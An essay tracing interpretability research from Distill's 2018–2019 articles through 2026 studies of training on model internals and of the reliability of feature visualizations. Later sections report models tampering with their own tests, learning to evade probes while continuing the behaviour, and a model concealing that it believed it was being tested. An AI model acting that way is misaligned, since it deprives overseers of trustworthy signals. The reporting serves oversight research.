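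User acceptance and human oversight can conflict. Weld and Bansal cited research in which merely explaining a claim made people think it more likely to be true. An explanation could persuade a patient to accept a bad recommendation, whereas an overseer needs explanations that make bad decisions easier to reject. Olah and his co-authors did not list acceptance or legal rights among their aims. They wrote that trustworthy interfaces should not lead users to false conclusions about a model.

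But the two kinds of work had a lot in common. Weld and Bansal also worried about systems with the wrong objective, citing the story of an automated factory that kills people to make more paperclips. They wanted users to be able to tell whether an AI was "right for the right reasons". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, funded part of their work with a grant. Talking about oversight therefore does not by itself set the Distill group apart from explainable AI.

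In the acknowledgments, the group thanked Tom Brown, Catherine Olsson, Daniel Dewey, Ajeya Cotra, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano for conversations about "the relationship of interpretability to safety". Dewey and Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which had funded the Distill prize partly because of risks from advanced AI. Brown, Amodei and Christiano had co-written a 2017 paper on training AI systems from human preferences, which the article cites in its main safety proposal. "Feature Visualization" had thanked Amodei too, but only in a general list. By March 2018, the group was discussing interpretability as a safety question with people who worked on AI risk.

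### Feedback on how a model decides

The article develops one safety proposal, in a paragraph near the end about interfaces that could change a network as well as display it. Many goals are too subtle to write as a formula, so researchers had begun to train models from people's judgments of their behaviour. Olah and his co-authors pointed out that this fails when a problem doesn't show up clearly in the behaviour people see. A model might discriminate so slightly in each case that no single answer looks wrong, or make decisions in a way that would cause harm only in situations that never arise in training.

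They suggested that people could also give feedback on how the model reached its decision. Suppose two networks both give a photograph a Labrador logit of 6. In one, floppy ears contribute all 6. In the other, ears contribute 1 and the lawn behind the dog contributes 5. Someone who sees only the answers will approve of both. Someone who sees the attributions can object to the lawn, and a developer could turn that objection into a penalty during training:

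$$L' = L + \lambda \max(0,\; A_{\text{lawn}})$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training error, $A_{\text{lawn}}$ is the lawn's attribution, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty adds 0.5 to the second network's error and nothing to the first's. This formula is only an illustration, since the article gives no formula or experiment for the proposal. It does note that almost all its techniques are differentiable, which means a computer can use gradients to find weight changes that alter the explanation.

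Weld and Bansal had approached the same problem differently. They described a simple model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned to associate asthma with lower risk, probably because patients with asthma got faster and more aggressive treatment. The model had a separate term for asthma, so a doctor could set that term to zero. Deep networks have no such term, and Weld and Bansal considered it an open problem how to turn a person's correction of an explanation into a change to the network.

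The proposal covers both ordinary fairness and the more distant worry about a system that behaves well only under its training conditions. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger quotes the 2018 passage and reports that Olah later compared the proposal to asking students to show their work.

Olah and his co-authors warned in brackets that training would optimize a model "to look the way we want in our interface", and that the model might fool people. In the Labrador example, the network could reduce the penalty either by ignoring the lawn or by carrying information about the lawn in a channel that people have labelled "dog". The interface would show a dog detector in both cases. InceptionV1 already mixes cars into its dog detectors without any such pressure.

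Feedback demands more of an interface than inspection does. If an interface has a blind spot, an inspector may miss a problem that happens to be there. If developers train a model on feedback from the interface, any change that moves a problem into the blind spot lowers the penalty, so training will tend to find such changes. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" acknowledges that this use would put its techniques "in the middle of an adversarial setting".

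### Training on internal signals in 2026

Eight years later, researchers tried versions of the idea on language models. Most of these versions replaced the person looking at pictures with probes that detect concepts in a model's activations.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false statements. One probe marked the factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimated how likely each claim was to be false. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each suspicious claim. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and these scores became part of the reward. The probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web.

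The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of that reduction, 35 points came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 10 from the trained model making fewer mistakes unprompted. Most of the benefit therefore depended on running the probes alongside the model. Training for 300 steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

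To address the 2018 problem, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text, so the new model could not raise its score by changing its own activations. The probes still worked on the trained model. It also made as many claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it had not become more accurate by saying less. They cautioned that longer training might change this. Unlike the reward proposed in 2018, theirs depended on whether a correction was good, not on why the model had made it.

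Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, came closer to putting a person in front of an interface. Developers often train language models on pairs of responses, one marked as better. Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts that distinguish the better responses from the worse ones. A person looks at the list and decides which concepts the model should not learn. One way to enforce the decision is to subtract a score for the concept from the reward:

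$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly a response expresses the unwanted concept. To test this, they altered about 5% of the training examples to teach a model traits such as overconfidence or excessive formality. Subtracting the score greatly reduced these traits. So did steering the model's activations during training, or adding a prompt that asked for the trait and removing the prompt afterwards. Deleting the words that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait affected a whole response. They also found that a widely used public dataset made a model easier to jailbreak.

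Before training begins, people using this method judge what the data would teach the model, whereas in the 2018 proposal they would judge how the model makes its decisions. Olah and his co-authors suggested examining the data too, by extending a method by Koh and Liang to show which training images had most caused the floppy-ear detectors to respond. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and training methods, reported that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a language model to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes.

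Some AI safety researchers call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". A July 2026 review, *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden*, describes an experiment in which a model solving programming problems could tamper with its own tests. A penalty based on a probe stopped the cheating in every run, even though the probe was right only about 80% of the time. In other experiments, models sometimes learned to avoid triggering a probe while continuing the behaviour it was meant to detect. The review considers such training acceptable if developers reserve other checks that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

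The main objection to training on interpretability tools is that interpretability should remain an independent test. A developer who trains on a tool can no longer treat a good result from it as strong evidence that a model is safe. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, responded in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that all training relies on imperfect measures of what people want, and that a model's internals may be the best place to look for some things, such as whether it acted for the right reasons. Training might spoil one probe but leave other tools intact. Nanda also doubted that interpretability was yet reliable enough to serve as an important test. One reader replied that companies would adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it did damage, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong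 place.

The independent test has become more valuable since that exchange in February 2026. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, text descriptions of activations helped Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. By December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needed to look inside its models because newer ones could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. If developers spoil the tools that reveal unstated beliefs and reasoning, they may have no good substitute.

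Developers can also use an internal signal without putting it in the reward. In Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), researchers built probes to detect reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. They found it in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three benchmarks. Their probes caught cases that a second model missed when it read the written reasoning. They proposed using the probes to pause training and find broken or impossible tasks, so that people can repair them before training continues.

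## Tests of whether the pictures can be trusted, from 2017 onward

Inspecting a model with interpretability tools only makes sense if the tools show what the model computes. In "The Building Blocks of Interpretability", Google's researchers questioned whether neurons have a consistent meaning that the pictures show accurately, and whether existing attribution methods are trustworthy.

The Distill researchers had compared the pictures with photographs and with varied pictures of the same neuron, but these checks relied on their own judgement of the images.

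Olah and his co-authors worried more about attribution, because when an output depends on a combination of activations, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose an output is $z = a_1 a_2$, and both activations rise from 0 to 1. If $a_1$ rises first, the output stays at 0 until $a_2$ rises, so $a_2$ seems to deserve all the credit. If the order is reversed, $a_1$ does. The formula the group used, activation times gradient, credits each with 1, although the output is only 1. They thought this was a minor problem between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is almost linear. In their experience, attribution to high-level features was also more consistent than attribution to pixels, but they gave no measurements.

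### Heatmaps that changed, and heatmaps that did not

One of the works they cited was by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. Its authors included Dumitru Erhan, who had introduced feature visualization in 2009. They added a constant $m$ to every input image and adjusted the first layer of the network to cancel it:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

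The adjusted network gives exactly the same answers as the original, so a heatmap of the important pixels should stay the same.

Kindermans and colleagues took a network that reads white handwritten digits on a black background and shifted the pixel values from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0. Heatmaps of plain gradients did not change, but heatmaps of gradient times pixel value did. For example, suppose the gradient is 2 everywhere. Before the shift, a white pixel in the digit scores 2 × 1 = 2 and a black background pixel scores 2 × 0 = 0. After the shift, the white pixel scores 0 and the black one scores −2, so the heatmap highlights the background.

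Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along the path from a reference image to the real one, gave stable results with a black reference image but not with a reference of all zeros. The black reference also failed when the researchers used a shift based on a drawing of a cat, which then appeared in the heatmap for a digit. They pointed out that a person would notice this in an image but might miss a similar error in a model that processes sound or text.

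The Distill group's formula also multiplies a value by a gradient, so it uses zero as its reference. That choice is easier to defend in a hidden layer, where zero usually means that a channel detected nothing, than in an image, where the meaning of zero depends on the pixel encoding. But anyone using an attribution to certify a model would still need to know which reference it used and whether another reasonable choice gives the same answer.

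In October 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues altered the network instead of the input in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Justin Gilmer had been the acting Distill editor for "The Building Blocks of Interpretability". The team replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through 17 stages. This destroys what the network has learned, so its heatmaps should change.

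Heatmaps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmaps throughout. The heatmap values for gradient times input and integrated gradients changed almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages. Both methods multiply by the image, which puts its shapes back into the heatmap.

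Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorized more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for these networks. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar-looking heatmaps. A heatmap that outlines a dog is therefore not good evidence that the network recognized the dog.

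The GradCAM result is mildly reassuring about the Distill group's method. In mixed5b, InceptionV1's last main layer, the gradient of a logit with respect to a channel is the same at every position. Summing activation times gradient across channels at each position therefore gives the GradCAM heatmap, except that GradCAM replaces negative totals with zero. This equivalence does not hold for earlier layers such as mixed4d, where the group did much of its work.

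The randomization test has critics too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images and the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. When an image shows a single object on a plain background, a heatmap has little else to highlight. Researchers still use the original test, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the heatmaps from its new method changed greatly when the weights changed. Passing the test is a minimum requirement for certification. A method that passes responds to what the network learned, but it may still misrepresent it.

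### Asking people to predict a channel's response

Someone who understands what a channel detects should be able to predict which images will activate it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to pick the strong one. For reference, they also saw nine images that activated the channel most and nine that activated it least. These were either pictures made with the 2017 method or ordinary photographs.

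Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with generated pictures and 92% with photographs. Without any examples, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for generated pictures and 91% for photographs. People who knew about neural networks did no better than those who did not.

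Borowski and colleagues also tested whether published pictures are unusually clear. Channels chosen for their clarity gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not significant. One could fairly object to the main comparison because photographs should help more when the test itself uses photographs. The researchers replied that people mostly want explanations so they can predict how a network will treat real images.

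But the 82% probably overstates how well people understood the channels. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated this kind of test with two other networks. They replaced the strongest examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking (25,000th out of 50,000), which reveal almost nothing about what a channel detects. Participants should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one network and 53.6% on the other, apparently by ruling out the photograph that looked like the weak examples, which they could do without knowing what the channel detected.

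One part of the 2020 study avoids this shortcut, because participants saw a single strong example and no weak ones. They answered correctly about 65% of the time with a generated picture and 73% with a photograph. These scores are lower partly because one example contains less information than nine, but they better reflect how much a reader can learn from a diagram with one picture per channel.

The main argument for generated pictures in 2017 was that they separate the cause of a response from things that often appear with it. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with 323 online participants in the experiment described earlier. The two images in each pair were copies of one photograph, with a square covering a different part of each. Generated pictures raised the score from 60% to 68%, about the same as photographs did. A participant who knew nothing about the channel could have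 scored 63% by always choosing the copy that left the main object visible. Two of the researchers took the test and did only one to six percentage points better than the participants.

This experiment directly tested the advantage Olah and his co-authors had described, and found no evidence of it. It was an imperfect test of causal understanding, because a square of fixed size may cover only part of what matters. Fel and colleagues' newer pictures did help people with the same kind of task, but according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), that experiment used units from the output layer. Inspectors need the least help with those units because each already has a class name.

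The most worrying result for certification came from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine networks, and photographs were more helpful than generated pictures for every network. For two of the networks, they then made the choice slightly harder by replacing the most extreme photographs with some that activate a unit more strongly than about 99 in 100 photographs do. Scores fell almost to chance with generated pictures and also fell sharply with photographs.

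A network's ordinary decisions involve many activations well below that level, so someone who knows only what activates a channel most could easily misjudge its effect on a typical image. Errors also add up when an explanation involves several channels. Even if 82% were a fair estimate, a person making five independent judgements would get all of them right only 37% of the time.

Researchers could test people's understanding of a whole small network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

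Colin and colleagues also designed two tests that participants could not solve by elimination. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in six more recent networks, then showed people a generated picture, nine photographs and heatmaps for each feature. Some participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words. A click scored 50 where the response was average for the image and 100 where it was highest. Between those two scores, the score rose evenly with the response's percentile rank among all points.

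The networks' median scores for clicking ranged from 71 to 86, so participants learned something. But they were most confident when describing features of DINOv2, which came last both for clicking and for how well different people's descriptions agreed. Feeling that one understands a feature is therefore weak evidence of understanding it. Participants saw the generated pictures together with photographs and heatmaps, so the study does not show how much the pictures contributed.

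### Different neurons with the same picture

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that feature visualization produced unrelated images, including the Mona Lisa, while the networks classified photographs almost exactly as before. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered InceptionV1.

They reasoned that if a generated picture of a cat shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons as photographs of cats. At each layer, they measured the correlation $r$ between the activations for two images and put it on a scale set by photographs:

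$$s = \frac{r_{\text{picture}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ compares two photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{picture}}$ compares a generated picture with photographs of its class. For a generated picture of a cat, a score of 1 means that the network processes it like another photograph of a cat, and a score of 0 means that the network processes it no more like a cat than like an aeroplane.

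The score stayed near 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers, then rose. Geirhos and colleagues accepted that the pictures might differ from photographs in simple features such as textures, but the mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects. They concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how a network processes natural images.

This conclusion is a little too broad. The tests used pictures of whole classes, while most of the pictures in the Distill articles show channels in hidden layers. Generated pictures are also meant to leave out the usual background, which should make them less similar to photographs. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who uses a picture of a class to explain how the network recognizes that class.

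They also proved a limit on what the images that activate a neuron most and least can reveal about it. Suppose someone knows exactly which images these are and what activations they produce. If the activations are 0 and 10, guessing 5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 5. Without further knowledge of the neuron, no method of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether another image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

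The two-pixel neuron from the explanation of the 2017 method shows why. Compare it with a second neuron that has a slightly different weight:

$$a = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2) \qquad a' = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - 2x_2)$$

| Left pixel, right pixel | $a$ | $a'$ |
|---|---|---|
| White, black | 2 | 2 |
| Black, white | 0 | 0 |
| White, white | 1 | 0 |

Both neurons reach their maximum of 2 on an image of white beside black, and the same image can minimize both. An inspector who sees only these pictures cannot tell the neurons apart, even though they respond differently to a plain white image. If a plain white image were the dangerous case, the inspector would have no warning.

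The theorem is about guarantees, so the pictures may still be useful in practice. People in the prediction experiments did better than chance, and trained networks may be more regular than the worst case the mathematics allows. But certifying a model as safe is more like giving a guarantee than making a good guess.

### Pictures as hypotheses

Geirhos and colleagues, who thanked Olah for discussions, still recommended the pictures for exploring a network, but not for confirming a claim about it. They suggested always combining the pictures with other methods, including looking at photographs from the dataset. Olah and his co-authors had already worked in much the same way, for example when they studied the channel that turned out to respond to fur.

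Many of these results are less damaging if a picture is only a hypothesis, because being wrong in a third of cases is not a serious problem for a hypothesis as long as somebody tests it. The 2015 dumbbell pictures, for example, gave engineers a good reason to check the training photographs.

The pictures are also less trustworthy if someone has deliberately altered the network. Nobody had a reason to hide anything from the Distill group in InceptionV1, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that such deception might rarely be realistic. A developer checking its own model can mostly ignore the risk, but a regulator checking a company's model can't, because the company may want to hide something. Geirhos and colleagues therefore advised against relying on feature visualization for audits by anyone who did not train the model. Their theorem and their test of the ordinary network apply to honest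 developers as well.

Photographs are an imperfect check on the pictures. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that whole photographs were often not enough to identify a feature, particularly in early layers, where a feature might respond to a single small patch, so it showed the patches instead. In newer networks, the place where a feature is active may not contain what causes the response, and an inspector who looks only there could pick the wrong part of the image as the cause. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) tested this by starting with a blank image and adding patches of a photograph one by one. The feature's activation recovered much faster with patches chosen by attribution than with patches chosen because the feature was most active there.

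Other researchers have tried to improve the pictures themselves. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) used statistics from real images to reduce the artifacts and repeated patterns that older methods often produce. For *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated pictures of 100 features without knowing which method had made them. All six rated the paper's method higher than two earlier ones, and their descriptions of its pictures agreed more closely.

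The raters judged how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared idea. They did not predict how the network would respond to images, so a clear but misleading set could also have scored well. To use such pictures as evidence that a model is safe, an inspector would still have to predict the model's responses to new images, including ones that activate a feature only moderately, and check those predictions by running the model.

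## Activation atlases in 2019: finding flaws by looking

"Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases" appeared in Distill on 6 March 2019, a year to the day after "The Building Blocks of Interpretability". Members of the group had looked at an activation atlas, a map made of pictures that show the activation vectors that commonly occur in a layer of a network, and predicted some of the network's mistakes. They tested the predictions on thousands of photographs, and Schubert measured how often the predictions came true.

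The group's earlier pictures showed either single neurons or the combinations of neurons that one photograph activated. Carter and colleagues compared neurons to letters. English is written with 26 letters, but a person who knows only the letters doesn't know which words people use. An atlas shows which combinations of neurons occur across a million photographs.

### From a million photographs to one map

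To make an atlas of one layer of InceptionV1, the computer:

1. runs a million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through the network
2. records the activation vector at one random position in each photograph, avoiding the edges
3. places the million vectors on a flat map, with similar vectors close together
4. draws a grid over the map and averages the vectors in each cell
5. generates a picture for each average and puts it in that cell

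The third step uses UMAP, a dimensionality reduction method similar to t-SNE, which Olah had used to make maps in 2015. In mixed4c, a layer near the middle of the network, UMAP reduces each vector from 512 numbers to two. The researchers could vary the size of each picture to show how many vectors it represents. The process takes between several minutes and several hours, and 100,000 vectors are often enough.

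Generating the pictures required a change to the 2017 method. The usual way to visualize a direction $v$ is to maximize $h \cdot v$, where $h$ is the activation vector that the generated image produces. The computer can raise this number by making $h$ longer, even if $h$ points in a rather different direction. Carter and colleagues instead maximized

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert)^n}$$

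This is the dot product multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, $n$ times over. Take $n = 2$ and $v = (1, 0)$:

| $h$ | $h \cdot v$ | Length of $h$ | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2³ / 2² = 2 |
| (3, 4) | 3 | 5 | 3³ / 5² = 1.08 |

The plain dot product is higher for the second vector, even though that vector's largest activation belongs to a neuron that $v$ does not include. The new score is higher for the first vector, which points in exactly the same direction as $v$. The pictures also improved when the researchers rescaled the activations to vary equally in all directions, though they did not fully understand why.

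"Activation Atlas" labels each cell with the class it most supports. To find that class, it applies the 2018 attribution formula (activation times gradient) to the vectors in the cell and averages the results. In early layers these labels are fairly arbitrary, because a simple texture is weak evidence for any particular class.

In the atlas of mixed4c, animal heads give way to fur, then to legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. Other regions contain text, fruit and people. Some changes are gradual, such as from one person to a crowd. Carter and colleagues warned that they had traced these changes along paths on the flat map and did not know what those paths looked like in the original space. They also noticed that the people pictured had uniform skin colour, and suspected that this reflected the training photographs. The article does not pursue this observation, which could have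 led to a fairness investigation.

### Comparing two classes

An atlas of a whole layer contains too much to show how the network recognizes any one class, so the researchers also made atlases of single classes. The mixed4d atlas for "fireboat" has separate groups of pictures for windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", but the surroundings help separate the two classes, because water counts towards "fireboat" and buildings count towards "streetcar". In Google's blog post announcing the work, also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the atlas for "red fox" includes snowy and wooded backgrounds, and the one for "ibex" has rocky hillsides.

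One way to build a class atlas is to keep only the activations that support the chosen class more than any other. This leaves out things that often accompany the class but are stronger evidence for something else, such as the fish around a snorkeler. The other way is to keep every activation that strongly supports the class, and the group used this one to compare classes. The first method could have hidden the suspicious pictures they found, because those pictures all strongly supported some third class.

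To compare two classes, the researchers plotted the difference in attribution horizontally and used t-SNE to group similar activations vertically. A picture far to the right is therefore much better evidence for one class than for the other. They described three comparisons that revealed flaws:

| Photograph of | Network can mistake it for | Suspicious picture | Third class it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
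| Snorkel | Scuba diver | Something round, shiny and metallic | Steam locomotive |
| Grey whale | Great white shark | Red stitching on a ball | Baseball |
| Frying pan | Wok | Noodles | Carbonara |

The researchers concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize divers' air tanks. Another detector seemed to respond both to the stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They called such detectors "multi-use" features, meaning they respond to very different things that look alike. That resemblance distinguishes them from the neuron for cats and cars, which Olah and his co-authors later explained by superposition.

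The noodles reveal a different kind of flaw, because the noodle detector correctly responds to noodles. The network had apparently learned to associate noodles with woks. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans, but did not report counting them. In 2015, their colleagues had offered the same kind of untested explanation for the arms attached to dumbbells. This time, the researchers could at least test whether the noodles affected the network's classification.

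### Pasting in a baseball

To test whether the network confused baseball stitching with a shark's mouth, the researchers added a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale. As predicted, the network's classification changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the classification changed again, to "baseball".

An example with invented numbers shows how both changes can happen. In mixed5b, the last main layer, activations affect the logits linearly, so the evidence from different positions adds up. Suppose each position the baseball covers adds 0.5 to the shark logit and 1.5 to the baseball logit, and doesn't change the whale logit.

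| Positions covered | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 11 | 4 | Grey whale |
| 4 | 12 | 13 | 10 | Great white shark |
| 9 | 12 | 15.5 | 17.5 | Baseball |

The shark score starts just below the whale score, so a little more evidence is enough to make it the highest. The baseball score starts much lower but rises faster.

The group then tested ten sample patches on 1,000 ImageNet training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two in five images. This rose to about half when they used the best of the four corners and the most effective size. A patch also covers part of the original object, which could change the answer by itself, so they compared each patch with a patch of random noise.

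In its own announcement, OpenAI reported that noodles in the corner of the image fooled the network 45% of the time and that some other attacks worked up to 93% of the time. These figures are for individual attacks, whereas the Distill figures summarize the ten patches. OpenAI did not give the size of the noodle patch, so it is unclear which of the two Distill figures to compare with the 45%.

### How much the patches prove

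An ordinary adversarial example shows that a network has a weakness, but a person can create one without understanding that weakness. In contrast, Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman (2021) argued in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* that fooling a network by pasting one natural image into another requires a person to understand the network's mistake well enough to exploit it by hand.

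Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in the Alignment Newsletter, his summary of recent research. He was excited that people could now construct adversarial examples by hand, which he thought clearly demonstrated that "we are learning something real about the network". He thought the natural next step was to fix the network, though this would require ways for people to adjust it as well as interpret it.

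The researchers had not been looking for the flaw involving noodles. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases*, Carter called it "something we didn't know about before" the atlas revealed it. An accuracy test would miss the flaw unless someone thought to include pictures of frying pans full of noodles.

But the group selected its examples. It acknowledged that some comparisons revealed no usable patches and some suspicious pictures had little or no effect when pasted in. The researchers did not state in the article how many comparisons they examined. The 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, so a person spending one minute on each would need more than 8,300 hours.

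The patches also test the pictures where they are most likely to be right, because the pictures show what activates a detector strongly, and a pasted baseball does that. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later found that people's predictions became much worse with slightly weaker activations, and the success of the patches does not contradict that.

Carter and colleagues wrote that the patches were far less effective attacks than adversarial patches, which a computer optimizes to fool a network. They had tested only one model, and they wrote that a different approach would probably be better for a systematic search.

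### Later searches

In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) ran such a search on another network, ResNet18. Their program first optimizes artificial patches that make one class look like another. It then searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce similar activations, tests the 300 closest, and keeps the ten that work best.

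They knew of nine successful attacks of this kind on ImageNet classifiers, including the three from the atlas article. The program found working patches for all nine without human help, and in most cases the patches had features similar to the originals. The flaws from 2019 were therefore not unique to InceptionV1. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, so its photographs probably caused at least some of these flaws.

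The program also found hundreds of new weaknesses, such as cats that make the network mistake envelopes for cartons. Most involved classes the network already tended to confuse. To test how a vehicle might fail to notice a pedestrian, Casper and colleagues tried to make ten kinds of clothing look like ten traffic-related objects. Only one natural patch in 1,000 worked on at least half the images. Studying how a network confuses a whale with a shark may therefore reveal little about more dangerous mistakes between unrelated things.

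People can also search for flaws systematically by looking. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) examined every ImageNet class in about 13 hours, or roughly 45 seconds per class. For each class, they split the evidence in the network's last hidden layer into components that vary separately across the training photographs. A person then looked at ten components, each shown with a generated picture, five training photographs and heatmaps. If the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class, and the photographs and heatmaps agreed, the person marked the component as spurious. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

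Bird feeders were visible in 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds. To test features like this, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that showed the feature but not the object the class names. Four networks classified pictures of bird feeders without hummingbirds as hummingbirds, and pictures of graffiti without freight cars as freight cars.

This is stronger evidence for finding flaws by looking than the three comparisons from 2019, because the search covered every class and the tests used whole, unedited photographs. The search depended on a network trained to resist adversarial examples, because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise. The searchers were therefore looking at a substitute for the other networks, which was still useful because the flaws came mostly from training photographs that those networks had also used.

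Neuhaus and colleagues also took the step Shah had hoped for. They corrected the logit of a class, $f_k$, by removing any positive contribution $\alpha_l$ from its spurious components:

$$f_k' = f_k - \sum_l \max(\alpha_l,\, 0)$$

If a photograph has a hummingbird logit of 12 and the bird feeder contributes 4 of it, the corrected logit is 8. The researchers scored how well each network's probabilities separated real examples of a class from photographs of the spurious feature alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The correction raised the special network's score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%, with no retraining. The researchers also transferred the correction to stronger networks, which had less room to improve. The score of one rose from 0.882 to 0.907.

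Olah's group later examined CLIP, an OpenAI vision system that can also read text in images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) includes atlases of CLIP that Carter made. The flaws that OpenAI described in its announcement, *Multimodal neurons*, involved individual neurons. One neuron responded to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

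Other neurons had more serious problems. One associated the Middle East with terrorism, and another responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI suggested that interpretability tools could help developers discover such associations before they caused harm, and hoped that studying CLIP would inform its decisions about releasing larger versions. But the researchers found no neuron for San Francisco, even though CLIP could often recognize photographs taken there and sometimes even identify the neighbourhood.

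### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas can miss things too, because it shows only averages of sampled activations. On a grid of 50 by 50 cells, a million vectors average 400 per cell. If a channel activates at 10 in four of a cell's 400 vectors and at zero in the rest, its average is 0.1, and the picture will probably not show it. Carter and colleagues warned that the wrong cell size can hide important features. The risk is greatest for rare features, which an inspector may particularly want to find.

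The sample also has to resemble the situations the inspector cares about. Shah considered the use of ordinary photographs the method's main insight, more so than the interactions between neurons that the paper emphasized. Most possible inputs look like nothing people would recognize, and he thought there was little to gain from explaining what a network does with them. But some accidents happen because a system meets conditions its developers did not expect, and an atlas made from training photographs does not include those conditions.

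The baseball attack partly gets around this problem. Baseballs and whales rarely appear together, but each had appeared in the training set, and a person looking at the atlas could guess what would happen if an image contained both. However, Carter and colleagues noted that the atlas gives little help in thinking about new combinations, because it does not show how neurons combine to make each vector.

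The researchers also listed several practical limits. Similar features appear in unrelated places in different layers' atlases, so a viewer cannot follow a feature through the network. Atlases of two slightly different models are equally hard to compare. A developer therefore can't use them to check whether retraining has fixed a flaw or introduced a new one. UMAP and t-SNE can produce different maps from the same activations, and each is sensitive to its settings. The researchers tried grouping the vectors with standard clustering methods instead, but thought the pictures looked worse.

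Researchers still make maps of this kind and still warn about their layout. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) introduced an interactive UMAP map of 32,000 concepts from the image model DINOv2 and cautioned that large clusters on it may be misleading.

In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked four pathologists to identify the tissue or cancer in each cell of atlases made from a medical vision model. For nine types of tissue, the pathologists' agreement was 0.58 on the atlases, compared with 0.75 on real scans, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

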